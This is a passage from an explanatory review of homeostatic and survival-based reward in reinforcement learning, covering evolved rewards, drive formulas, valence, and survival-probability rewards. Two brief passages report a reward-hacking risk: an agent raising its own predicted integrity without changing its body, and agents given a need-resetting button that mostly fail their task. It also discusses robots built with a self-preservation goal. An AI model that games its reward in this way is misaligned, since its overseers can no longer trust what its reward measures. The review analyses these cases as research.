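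At the start, all weights were close to zero, so the first agents had almost no incentive to eat. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in nearly all agents in all five runs, and mostly above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. Random mutation alone scatters the weights in all directions, so selection must have made them positive. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the evidence required for the argument, because death, inheritance and variation together produced a reward for something the body requires, without a designer choosing its sign.

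The other results were less tidy:

| Food supply | Evolved rewards |
|---|---|
| Scattered evenly | Food strongly positive; movement strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Scattered evenly in a smaller area | Food only slightly positive; no clear pattern for movement |
| Concentrated in the centre | Almost no change from the starting weights |
| Concentrated in one corner, then moved to the next | Food positive; movement mostly negative |
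| Normal food plus food with little energy | Normal food positive; poor food anywhere from negative to positive |
| Normal food plus poison | Normal food positive; poison positive in most runs |

A positive reward for movement is surprising, because movement uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that it helps newborns, which have not yet found any food and need a reason to move. The positive rewards for poison are harder to explain by survival, since poison takes energy away. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection tightly constrains the most important reward and lets the less important ones vary.

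Where food was easy to find, the rewards hardly evolved, even though the agents were still mortal. When the researchers doubled the energy agents used just to stay alive, 90% of populations died out within about a million steps, and all of them died out when the researchers instead doubled the energy used to move. So mortality produced a strong reward for eating only within a fairly narrow range of difficulty, which the researchers had to find by trial and error.

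The equation also limits what could evolve because it omits the agent's energy level, so a starving agent and a full one get the same reward for a meal. The agents can sense their energy and may learn to act on it, but they evolved a taste for food rather than a homeostatic drive.

An agent can't learn from its own death, which is a reason to expect selection to produce fear in advance. In the follow-up study, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators that hunt the food-eating agents, and gave both species evolvable rewards for seeing prey and predators. In three of five runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, which works like fear. In the other two, most prey found predators attractive and other prey strongly attractive. Kanagawa and Doya hypothesize that living in groups protected these prey in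 place of fear. Prey evolved stronger fear when predators had wider mouths and could catch prey across a broader part of their front.

Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pits that drained 10 units of energy from an agent per collision, a serious loss when breeding takes 20 to 30. Two of the seven populations died out. In all five that survived, the sight of a pit became rewarding. Food tended to accumulate around the pits, so agents that approached them ate more, though many died there. Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and it preserves the individual body only as far as that helps, so these agents did not evolve the wariness of pits that a drive to preserve the body should at least produce.

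Eating acquired a negative reward among the predators with the largest mouths, even though they needed to eat to live just as the others did. This is probably because predators with high rewards for eating wiped out their own food supply. In one run that the researchers excluded, such predators went extinct after the number of prey suddenly fell.

Selection can also produce drives that differ from those a designer expects a body to need. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) evolved the controllers of e-pucks, which are small wheeled research robots. The designers had set the strength with which hunger promotes exploration to 0.6. In three runs, evolution reduced it to 0.48, 0.13 and −0.19, so in the last run hunger discouraged exploration. Evolution also weakened the built-in reflex to avoid obstacles, from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79. There were only three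 runs, and a weaker link between hunger and exploration doesn't mean that the robots stopped seeking energy.

### Whose need is it?

Suppose a designer or an evolutionary simulation has given a robot a drive that makes it monitor its battery, leave its task when the charge gets low and return to its charger. Philosophers and cognitive scientists who take the *enactive* approach would say that the need for charge still isn't the robot's own. In their view, living things give events significance through their own activity, because some events help them continue to exist and others threaten to end them.

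Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, ask how to build a system to which features of the world matter from its own point of view, not just its designer's. Many roboticists had hoped a body with sensors and motors would be enough. Froese and Ziemke think such a body is necessary, but that meaning also depends on a kind of autonomy that sensing and moving can't supply. The standard design principles for embodied robots call for a "value" system that signals to the robot whether an action was good or bad, and they let the designer decide what counts as good.

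A set point shows the difficulty. If the designer sets the target charge at 80%, the robot will treat a charge of 50% as a shortage. If the designer then changes the target to 20%, the robot will treat the same charge as a surplus, although nothing about its battery or its prospects has changed. A dog is different, because starvation is bad for it regardless of any target a person sets.

Froese and Ziemke propose two requirements. The first is *constitutive autonomy*: the system generates its own identity, as a cell does when it builds the membrane that encloses it. The second is Di Paolo's *adaptivity*: the system regulates its interactions with the world in relation to a limit of viability. Guckelsberger and Salge point out that a robot could meet the second requirement with a limit that a programmer imposed, but it would then fail the first. On this view, the designer should create conditions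 in which a self-maintaining system can form, and not design the system's architecture.

On the enactive view, whether a need is an agent's own depends on how the agent works now, whatever its history. Natural selection gave a dog its hunger much as a programmer gives a robot its set point, but the dog's hunger counts as its own because its metabolism continually rebuilds its body and stops if it doesn't eat. Even the evolved agents of Kanagawa and Doya don't meet this standard, since their energy is a number in a program and they "die" when the program deletes them. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) argues that evolutionary ideas can improve several parts of reinforcement learning but can't by themselves settle what makes something an agent. It looks for an answer in the thermodynamics of how the first living things sustained and copied themselves.

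The importance of the objection depends on why the robot is built. Froese and Ziemke are mainly interested in robots as models of natural minds, and they accept that the limitation may not matter to engineers. A robot that recharges on time keeps running whether or not the need to recharge is its own. But the objection counts against the claim that such a robot would understand, from its own case, why anyone should care about staying alive.

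Guckelsberger and Salge try to meet the enactive requirements with a general-purpose value. They suggest that an agent should maximise its empowerment, the information that its actions can carry about its future states. Empowerment can be calculated from the agent's own sensors and actuators without specifying a task, and it falls to zero when the agent can no longer influence anything it perceives. A battery level may not, since someone can switch off a robot whose battery is full. Empowerment also comes in degrees. An agent crossing a narrow bridge in high wind may be intact wherever it stands, but its prospects are worse near the edge, and its empowerment is lower there even before anything has gone wrong.

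They call empowerment "sufficiently intrinsic" but acknowledge two limits. Maximising it can't make an agent's existence precarious if it isn't already, and they have to assume that a boundary between the agent and the world already exists. A further problem is that a mortal agent won't maximise empowerment unless somebody builds in that rule, even though "keep your ability to act" is a less arbitrary instruction than "keep your charge at 80%" and harder to get wrong for a particular body.

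The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" don't help much here. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* proposes homeostasis as an open-ended objective for autonomous agents and describes it as an "extrinsic motivation", although the variables being regulated are inside the body. Singh and colleagues find intrinsic and extrinsic reward hard to distinguish, because in animals every reward signal arises internally.

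### Machines whose own material is at risk

In a 2019 paper on what they called feeling machines, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a different remedy. They too began by asking whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. They suggested giving it the overarching goal of preserving itself, and a body that makes this a real problem. Damasio later co-wrote the argument from embodiment.

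Most robots are made of rigid, tough materials, which protect them from harm but leave them little to regulate. Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft materials with sensors distributed throughout. A soft skin can stretch, tear or be punctured, and the sensors can detect where this happens and how severe it is. The robot could then learn to associate what it sees and hears with what happens to its body, so that it would come to treat the sight of a sharp object as a sign of possible damage.

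This answers part of the enactive objection. In the set-point example, the designer could move the boundary between shortage and surplus at will. The limits of a soft robot's viability are physical, so a torn actuator stays broken whatever the designer decides, and a set point that ignores those limits will eventually lead to a breakdown. A simulated body has no such independent limits, because a programmer writes both the target and the conditions of failure.

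Still, fragile material doesn't by itself give a robot a motive to survive, any more than mortality does. A rubber glove full of sensors can register a tear in detail, but nothing in it favours staying intact. Man and Damasio supply the motive by giving the machine the goal of self-preservation. An enactivist would add that a soft robot doesn't produce its own skin. Even a material that seals its own punctures does only a small part of what a cell does, since the robot's other components still come from a factory. The soft body does contribute consequences that the designer can't edit, and detailed information about them. A drive needs both to track the body's real condition.

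### Valence and stress

An agent needs a forecast to act on such information before it is too late. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe an agent with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of its actions. Since the agent is part of the world, the model has to cover the agent too, and its predictions should include how well the current policy will preserve the agent's integrity. The researchers define *valence*, the positive or negative character of an emotional state, in terms of changes in this prediction. Valence is positive when the agent learns that it is more likely to stay intact than it had expected, and negative when it learns that it is less likely to.

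They give no equation, but one can put a simple version in terms of health. If $\hat{H}_t$ is the agent's estimate, at time $t$, of its probability of surviving the next ten steps, then

$$\text{valence}_t = \hat{H}_t - \hat{H}_{t-1}$$

In the earlier example, a body can be healthy, damaged or dead. If the agent estimates its ten-step health accurately, damage has a valence of −0.21 when the body can repair itself and −0.48 when it can't. A successful repair has a valence of +0.21.

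On this definition, an agent that is damaged and stays damaged has a valence of zero from the second step on, because nothing is getting worse. Tracking the continuing damage requires another measure. Christov-Moore and colleagues use *stress*, a prediction of reduced integrity that the agent can't immediately resolve. One could measure stress by adding up how far predicted health falls below an acceptable level at each step. If that level is 0.7, the damaged body that can repair itself, whose health is 0.59, would accumulate 0.11 per step until the repair succeeds.

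Valence concerns a particular event or action, while persistent stress indicates that the agent's whole way of coping is failing and that its world model, its policy or both need revision. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that in complex organisms, severe or accumulated stress often determines how open the brain becomes to change. A robot could do something similar by learning faster and exploring more as stress builds up. If its usual charger stopped working, for example, small adjustments to its route would be useless, and it would need to look for power somewhere else.

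Both signals depend on predicted integrity, and predictions can be wrong. A robot with a faulty damage sensor might have a positive valence while it falls apart. The first condition of embodiment makes this worse, since the world can act directly on the model that makes the prediction. If the robot could also alter that model, and its reward depended on valence, it could earn reward by raising its predictions of integrity without changing its body. Sutton and Barto avoid this by placing the calculation of reward beyond the agent's control, but if an agent is wholly part of its environment, no place for that calculation is guaranteed to be out of its reach.

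None of this requires the agent to feel anything, since a program can compute the valence in the equation above with one subtraction. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that changes in predicted integrity form the *basis* of an affective signal, and they present their paper as the outline of a research programme. They also write of turning a "what" into a "who", for whom its own condition matters, which suggests a larger ambition, but they offer no test of whether a machine has become a "who".

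Man and Damasio expected their machines to have equivalents of feelings, but they allowed that a robot might benefit from behaving as if it had feelings even if it never had an inner life like a person's. Damasio's wider theory gives a reason for this caution. It holds that feelings are how the state of a creature's body appears in its mind, so feelings require a mind, whereas homeostasis is far older than minds. Bacteria regulate their internal chemistry and move away from toxins, but Damasio doesn't credit them with feelings.

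## Drive as distance from a set point

The best-known rule for turning the state of a body into a reward comes from the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, who expressed Clark Hull's idea of drive as a formula. They set out the theory in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011). In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), they added simulations and compared them with experiments on animals. Their main result is that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can, if it discounts the future.

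### From a deviation to a reward

Suppose a body has $N$ internal variables $h_1, \dots, h_N$, such as energy and water, each with a set point $h_i^*$. Write $H$ for the whole list of current values. The drive is

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are free parameters. Drive is zero at the set point and grows in every direction away from it. When an event moves the body from $H_t$ to $H_{t+1}$, the reward is the fall in drive:

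$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

A meal therefore has no fixed value. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive from a single need is the square of the deviation. A meal that supplies 2 units of food then has these values:

| Food deficit | Thirst deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 6.1 |

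The first three rows show satiety. The same meal gives a smaller reward to an agent that has just eaten, and it punishes one that is already full. The reward also rises and then falls with the size of the meal. At a deficit of 4, a meal of 4 units gives a reward of 16, a meal of 6 gives 12 and a meal of 8 gives nothing, because it leaves the agent as far above the set point as it was below. In earlier models, which multiplied the size of a meal by the agent's need, a bigger meal was always better.

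The last row shows that needs compete, since thirst halves the value of the meal. If the thirsty agent eats anyway, a second meal would be worth 0.5, while a drink of 2 units would be worth 10.8. The reward thus pushes the agent to meet whichever need is furthest from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

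The formula also produces risk aversion. At a food deficit of 4, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 12. A coin toss between no meal and a meal of 4 units supplies the same amount of food on average, but its average reward is 8. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average food supply, one steady and one erratic. Average intake matched the energy the agent used, so its internal state stayed near the set point, and it learned to prefer the steady compartment. They suggest that animals avoid such gambles because a rare, large deviation might kill them, but the formula contains no fatal limit and penalises large deviations more than proportionally whether or not they are dangerous.

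Yoshida and colleagues add that these agents are loss-averse, and connect this with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose under risk. At a deficit of 4, losing 2 units of food gives a reward of −20, while gaining 2 gives a reward of 12. The agents match prospect theory only partly, because the theory says people typically take risks to escape a certain loss. For the agent, a certain loss of 2 units gives −20, and a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 4 gives −24 on average, so it avoids this gamble too. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledged in 2014 that their drive function did not account for the difference between gains and losses.

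The formula gives the same drive at equal distances above and below the set point, although a flat battery may be far more dangerous to a robot than an overfull one. It also has no separate weights for the different needs, so how much each need counts depends on the units used to measure it. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius makes every temperature deviation 1.8 times as large, and with these exponents it more than triples the drive from temperature alone.

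### Which exponent goes where

These effects depend on the exponents, and the published versions of the theory disagree about them:

| Version | Drive as printed | Condition on exponents | Printed effect of an unrelated need on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keramati and Gutkin, 2011 | $m$-th root of a sum of $n$-th powers | $m > n > 2$ | Negative |
| Keramati and Gutkin, 2014 | $m$-th root of a sum of $n$-th powers | $n > m > 1$ | Positive |
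| Yoshida and colleagues, 2025 | $r$-th root of a sum of $m$-th powers | $m > n > 1$ | Negative |

The 2011 condition doesn't fit the formula beside it. With $m = 4$ and $n = 3$, the drive from a single need is the deviation to the power of 0.75. A meal of 2 units would then be worth 1.1 at a deficit of 4 and 1.7 at a deficit of 2, so a hungrier agent would value food less. The 2014 condition gives the intended behaviour. The 2025 version puts $m$ inside the sum and prints the root as $r$, which is evidently the $n$ of the accompanying text. Read that way, it agrees with the 2014 condition.

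The 2014 paper prints the wrong sign for the effect in the last column, although its text describes the effect as an inhibition. The effect is also negative in the worked example, where thirst lowered the value of the meal from 12 to 6.1. The inhibition requires $m > 1$. At $m = 1$, the drive is a plain sum over the needs, so thirst has no effect on the value of food.

The 2014 paper also describes $m = n = 1$ as straight-line (Euclidean) distance, but that distance corresponds to $m = n = 2$, as in the other two versions. With straight-line distance and only one need, a meal of 2 units is worth 2 whether the deficit is 4 or 2. Hunger then makes food more rewarding only if some other need is also unmet.

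### Why reward and stability coincide

The equivalence between reward and stability takes a few lines of algebra and holds for any choice of exponents. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$. The return is

$$G = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after $D_0$ appears twice, once with the coefficient $-\gamma^{t-1}$ and once with $+\gamma^t$. Together these make $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. If the agent goes on indefinitely and its drive stays bounded, then

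$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, the drive it starts with, and $1-\gamma$ is positive, so the policy with the highest return is the one with the smallest discounted sum of future drives. Since drive is distance from the set point, maximising reward is equivalent to staying near the set point.

For example, let three agents start with a food deficit of 4, and let each meal supply 2 units, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ as before:

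| Behaviour | Drive at each step | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats straight away | 16, 4, 0 | 15.6 | 16 |
| Waits for one step, then eats | 16, 16, 4, 0 | 14.0 | 16 |
| Lets the deficit grow to 6, then eats | 16, 36, 16, 4, 0 | 10.6 | 16 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent that eats straight away does best, and the one that starves itself first does worst. The penalty for starving is fairly mild because, when the agent eats, it regains most of the reward it lost.

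Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers paths that end at the set point. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gives the identity for an episode that stops after $T$ steps, wherever the agent is by then:

$$G = D_0 - \gamma^{T-1} D_T - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}\right)$$

The final drive lacks the factor $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts ten times as much as it would if the agent were only passing through that state, so the drive that a program records when an agent dies strongly affects the return. Because drive is never negative, the identity also limits the return to at most $D_0$, the reward for relieving all the need the agent began with.

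### What discounting does

At $\gamma = 1$ the factor $1-\gamma$ is zero, so the sum over the agent's life disappears. Only the difference between the first drive and the last remains, which is why all three agents in the table have a return of 16. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills, with height standing for drive. If climbing a metre always loses as much reward as descending a metre gains, no matter when it happens, the total depends only on where the walk starts and ends. A walker who discounts will go down early and stay at the bottom for as long as possible. An agent that doesn't discount has no reason to avoid a long and dangerous detour if it ends up in the same place.

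Keramati and Gutkin concluded that an agent must discount future rewards to keep its body stable, and suggested that this is why animals discount. A reviewer of the 2014 paper objected that the theory explains a problem that arises only within its own formalism, and thought it much more plausible that animals discount because the future is hard to predict. In reply, they withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation, but maintained that maximising reward without discounting would not protect homeostasis.

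The algebra supports the reviewer. If the designer penalised the agent at every step by its current drive, instead of rewarding a fall in drive, the three agents in the table would score −4, −20 and −56 without discounting, and eating straight away would again be best. Discounting is necessary because the reward is the change in drive, and a designer who uses the penalty instead can get homeostasis without discounting.

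Work on *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, provides a good reason to use the difference anyway. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) explains that such additions often have unintended consequences, as when an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in tiny circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues found a safe form. The designer gives each state a number, its potential, then rewards the agent for increases in potential and penalizes it for decreases. The extra rewards over any loop back to the same state add up to zero, so they can't change which policy is best.

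In the version for discounted rewards, the shaping reward is $\gamma$ times the new potential minus the old one. If the potential is minus the drive, the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = \underbrace{(D_t - \gamma D_{t+1})}_{\text{shaping}} - \underbrace{(1-\gamma) D_{t+1}}_{\text{penalty for need}}$$

The shaping part gives the agent immediate feedback on whether an action helped, and the penalty gives it a reason to regulate. At $\gamma = 1$ the penalty vanishes, and the agent receives feedback about a goal that it doesn't have. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the penalty at each step is only 1% of the drive. Yoshida and colleagues also point out the connection with shaping. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida et al., 2021) compares homeostatic rewards and finds that those based on the difference in drive performed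 best.

### Acting before the disturbance

Hull's theory had no explanation for animals that respond before they are in need. Keramati and Gutkin's reward favours such behaviour without any addition. Their example from 2011 is an animal at its normal temperature that receives a signal that cold is coming. It can shiver at once and warm itself by $k$ degrees. One step later the cold lowers its temperature by $l$ degrees, and after another step its temperature returns to normal. If $D(x)$ is the drive at a deviation of $x$ degrees, the return simplifies to

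$$V(k) = -(1-\gamma)\left[D(k) + \gamma D(k-l)\right]$$

If the expected drop is 2 degrees, the drive is the squared distance from the set point and $\gamma = 0.9$, an animal that doesn't shiver has a return of −0.36, and one that first warms itself by 1 degree has a return of −0.19. Being slightly too warm and then slightly too cold is better than being very cold once. The best response is a little under 1 degree, and it approaches half the expected drop as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 1$, every response has a return of zero.

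This result also depends on the exponents. With straight-line distance and a single need, a degree of excess warmth now carries a slightly larger penalty than a degree of cold later, so the best policy is not to shiver at all. The condition printed in 2011 would rule out anticipation for the same reason.

The 2014 paper tests the idea against an experiment in which rats received a distinctive signal each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, an agent that noticed the signal could either start a warming response or do nothing, and the ethanol followed an hour later. Averaged over 500 simulated agents, the warming response became the preferred choice,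 and it caused overheating when the ethanol didn't come. The simulation shows that the reward favours anticipation, but the researchers supplied the warming response as one of only two options. An agent that had to discover the response itself would face a harder task.

A reviewer thought Keramati and Gutkin had just reinvented *incentive salience*, a theory in which learned signals motivate an animal even when it has no current deficit. They replied that in the theory's mathematical version, the animal multiplies a learned value by its present need. The rat's temperature is still normal when the signal comes, so on their reading this version gives the rat no motive to warm up.

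### Staying away from extremes

The proof assumes that the agent can move freely through all internal states. A reviewer pointed out that real bodies can't do this, because an animal whose temperature reaches 45 °C will never get back to 37 °C. In the theory, the agent can make that trip and return, and is only penalized for the detour. The theory also faces the familiar problem that an agent can't learn from its own death.

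Keramati and Gutkin answered with a simulation. An agent has one internal variable, which starts at 30 and has a set point of 0. On each trial the agent moves the variable up or down by 1. It has learned nothing at first, so it moves at random, and long runs in one direction are rare. The chance of ten outward steps in a row is about 1 in 1,000. Each outward step also brings a punishment, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it in the same state. One agent's variable never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61, and the average settled at the set point.

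So an agent can learn to avoid extreme states without visiting them, which partly solves the problem of learning about death. But the limit of 61 was observed in one set of runs and is unrelated to where a body would fail. At least one agent more than doubled its initial deviation, and would have died if the fatal limit had been 50. The simulation is also very forgiving. Every step is small and reversible, and the variable doesn't drift when left alone, so hesitating does the agent no harm.

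The researchers found the same avoidance with no discounting at all, where their theorem gives the agent no reason for it. This is probably because the agent is punished immediately for a step away from the set point, but needs much longer to learn that the reward for returning will offset the punishment. If so, the agent stays safe because it learns slowly, not because of the policy it would eventually reach.

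### Taste, overeating and drugs

The editors of *eLife*, which published the 2014 paper, objected more broadly that obesity and drug use in people and animals are hard to reconcile with a theory in which all reward serves the body's stability. The journal first rejected the paper, then accepted it after an appeal and revisions.

Part of the reply concerns taste. Digestion takes hours, but a hungry animal finds food rewarding immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that taste and smell supply an estimate of what the food will do for the body, written $\hat{K}$, and that the brain calculates reward from the estimate:

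$$r = D(H) - D(H + \hat{K})$$

This assumption explains why food delivered straight into a vein is not rewarding even though it reduces the animal's need, and why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories. Dayan similarly treats the pleasure of eating as an early guess at the food's long-run value, which the gut later confirms or corrects. The assumption makes the theory more realistic but weakens the theorem because, as Keramati and Gutkin state, maximizing reward and keeping the body stable coincide only as long as the animal's estimate of how much the food will reduce its need is unbiased.

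To model overeating, they added a bonus $T$ to the reward for especially tasty food, regardless of need. With a squared drive, this is the same as raising the set point by $T/2K$, where $K$ is the amount of nutrient in a meal. If a meal supplies 2 units and the bonus is 8, eating it at the original set point gives a reward of +4 instead of −4, and the agent behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher. In simulations, agents that started at −50 returned to the set point on ordinary food and overshot it on tasty food.

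The bonus makes overeating compatible with the theory but hardly explains it, because a designer could fit almost any excess by adding a suitable bonus. Keramati and Gutkin mostly referred to work in progress when discussing drug use. They suggested that repeated use might shift the set point, and a later extension of the theory models how cocaine use escalates.

### What the proof assumes

Another reviewer noted that Keramati and Gutkin claimed to prove that seeking reward is equivalent to physiological stability, when they had built stability into their definition of drive. Keramati and Gutkin accepted the point and added the words "Within this framework" to the abstract. The objection is correct, and it limits what the theorem can contribute to the argument about embodiment. The theorem shows that an agent will regulate its body if its reward is a fall in drive, but it does not explain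 why a body should come with such a reward. Keramati and Gutkin also say that their theory covers only rewards served by a regulatory system. It leaves out the appeal of novelty and company, and in nature parents may sacrifice their own stability for their young.

One reviewer also argued that the exponents are arbitrary, which undermines the theory's claim to describe what an animal *ought* to do, since different exponents make different behaviour optimal. Another doubted that anyone could prove the theory wrong and suspected that the simulations matched the data only because of fine-tuning. Keramati and Gutkin replied that they had set the parameters using the first part of each experiment and then predicted the rest. They also listed five predictions, one of which concerns an animal that has been getting 1 g of food per lever press and suddenly gets 0.125 g. Their theory predicts that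 the animal will press in a short burst, because the first small portion leaves it well below its set point, and then settle into a steady rate. A simple controller that responds only when the level drops below a threshold would change to the new rate without a burst.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted the theory to salt-deprived rats. Such rats drink strong sodium solutions they normally avoid. They drink lithium solutions just as readily, apparently because lithium tastes like sodium, but show little interest in potassium. The simulated rats had the same preferences. Their learning signals, the differences between expected and actual reward, also rose with deprivation and fell with satiety, as dopamine signals do in real rats.

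The match with dopamine is more informative than the match with behaviour, because the researchers didn't use the dopamine recordings to set the parameters. They did use behaviour, fitting six parameters, including the set point and the penalty for drinking, to a single figure, the rats' 10% preference for potassium over sodium. They also assumed that sodium and lithium give the same taste estimate.

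Metoyer's experiments show a different gap, between what the best policy would do and what an agent learns. A simulated agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, and the drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75. In some runs the agent could also press a button that set all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the button and in 0 of 20 with it.

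An episode in which the agent fails the task can earn at most 0.75, the ceiling from the identity above. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked for each task, some route that completed the task earned more, so the reward did not favour failure. The best policies found completed the task and pressed the button once or twice. The agents that failed kept acting almost at random, which suggests they had not learned to exploit the reward. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run of the first task succeeded again.

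These needs were numbers that did not represent the state of any body, so the agent lost nothing by resetting them. Pressing the button brings the drive to zero, which is perfect regulation under the formula. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy keeps the measured variables near their set points, whether or not they reflect a body's condition.

### A body that changes by itself

Keramati and Gutkin's original agent lacks one of the conditions of embodiment, because its internal state does not drift towards death. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that this state changes only when the agent acts, so once the agent reaches its set point, it can stay there for ever by doing nothing. The original theory also discounts rewards by the number of actions, not how long they take, so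 a bite of food and a night's sleep count as the same delay to later rewards.

They moved the theory to continuous time and gave the agent a body that uses up its resources whether or not it acts. The reward at each moment is the rate at which drive is falling, $r(t) = -\mathrm{d}D/\mathrm{d}t$. Write $J$ for the discounted total of future drive, with $D(s)$ the drive at time $s$:

$$J(t) = \int_t^{\infty} \gamma^{\,s-t} D(s)\, \mathrm{d}s$$

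Integration by parts then gives the value of following a policy from time $t$:

$$V(t) = D(t) + \ln(\gamma)\, J(t)$$

The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the policy with the highest value again has the smallest total drive. The factor $-\ln\gamma$ replaces $1-\gamma$, and the two are close when $\gamma$ is near 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, they are 0.105 and 0.1. At $\gamma = 1$ the logarithm is zero and the result disappears, as before.

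The continuous version defines drive as the straight-line distance from the set point. Needs still compete, but an agent whose only unmet need is food gets no more reward from eating when it is very hungry than when it is slightly hungry. Laurencon and colleagues say the reward grows with need, but in their formula this happens only when another need is also unmet.

In their simulation, the agent starts without a model of how its body works. One neural network learns to predict how actions change the body and surroundings, and another learns to estimate $J$. The agent can walk, run, eat and sleep, and it has to rest when it gets too tired. After training, its estimate of future drive was lower near whichever resource it lacked, so it had learned where to go for what it needed.

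Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, ran a version with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent started with very little of either. Early in training its stores fell below zero, which is impossible for a real nutrient. The drive was then large but finite, and the simulation had no terminal state, so the agent kept exploring until it found food. By about 8,000 steps it was keeping the first resource near its set point and approaching the set point of the second. After 14,000 steps its behaviour had levelled off, and it travelled directly between the two sources.

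## Survival probability as reward, and how death is scored

The drive formula measures how far a body is from its set point but doesn't specify where the body fails. Yoshida instead derived a reward from the probability of survival.

### From staying alive to a reward

In this formulation, the state $s$ determines $p(s)$, the probability that the agent will still be alive at the next step. The goal is to stay alive for $T$ steps. Along one particular sequence of states, the chance of doing so is the product of the survival probabilities. A policy $\pi$ can lead to many sequences $\tau$, so its overall chance is an average:

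$$P(\text{alive for } T \text{ steps} \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_t)\right]$$

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise sums, and this is an average of products. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, but here the logarithm would sit outside the average. Yoshida gets round this with a *variational bound*, a common tool in machine learning. For any probability distribution $Q$ over sequences,

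$$\log P(\text{alive} \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log P(\text{alive} \mid \tau)] - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P(\tau \mid \pi)) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P(\tau \mid \text{alive}, \pi))$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. Dropping the last term therefore leaves a lower bound on the left-hand side. If $Q$ is the distribution of sequences that the policy itself produces, the middle term is zero as well, and

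$$\log P(\text{alive} \mid \pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(s_t)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary sum of rewards, with $r_t = \log p(s_t)$. Any standard algorithm can maximise it.

A policy that maximises the bound may not maximise the probability of survival. Suppose one policy always gives the agent a 50% chance of surviving. A second policy leads, with equal odds, to a state where survival is certain or to one where the chance is 10%, so the agent survives 55% of the time. The average log-probability is −0.69 for the first policy and −1.15 for the second, so the log reward is higher for the policy with the lower chance of survival. The two criteria agree when the policy always leads to the same sequence of states, because the average then covers only that sequence.

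The derivation also needs $p(s)$ to be above zero everywhere. If survival were certain inside the viability zone and impossible outside it, the reward would be zero inside and minus infinity outside, and the agent would get no warning as it approached the edge. Yoshida therefore makes the survival probability fall gradually along a curve.

### A battery with a survival curve

Yoshida tested the reward in a world of nine squares containing two objects, A and B. The agent can move or eat. Its battery holds up to 100 units, drains by 1 per step and gains 5 when the agent eats A. Eating B, the poison, halves the chance of survival. Apart from poison, the chance of surviving a step at battery level $E$ is

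$$p(E) = \exp\left(-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right)$$

so the reward is $-(E-60)^2/1000$:

| Battery level | Chance of surviving the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 or 70 | 0.90 | −0.1 |
| 40 or 80 | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| 20 or 100 | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| 0 | 0.03 | −3.6 |

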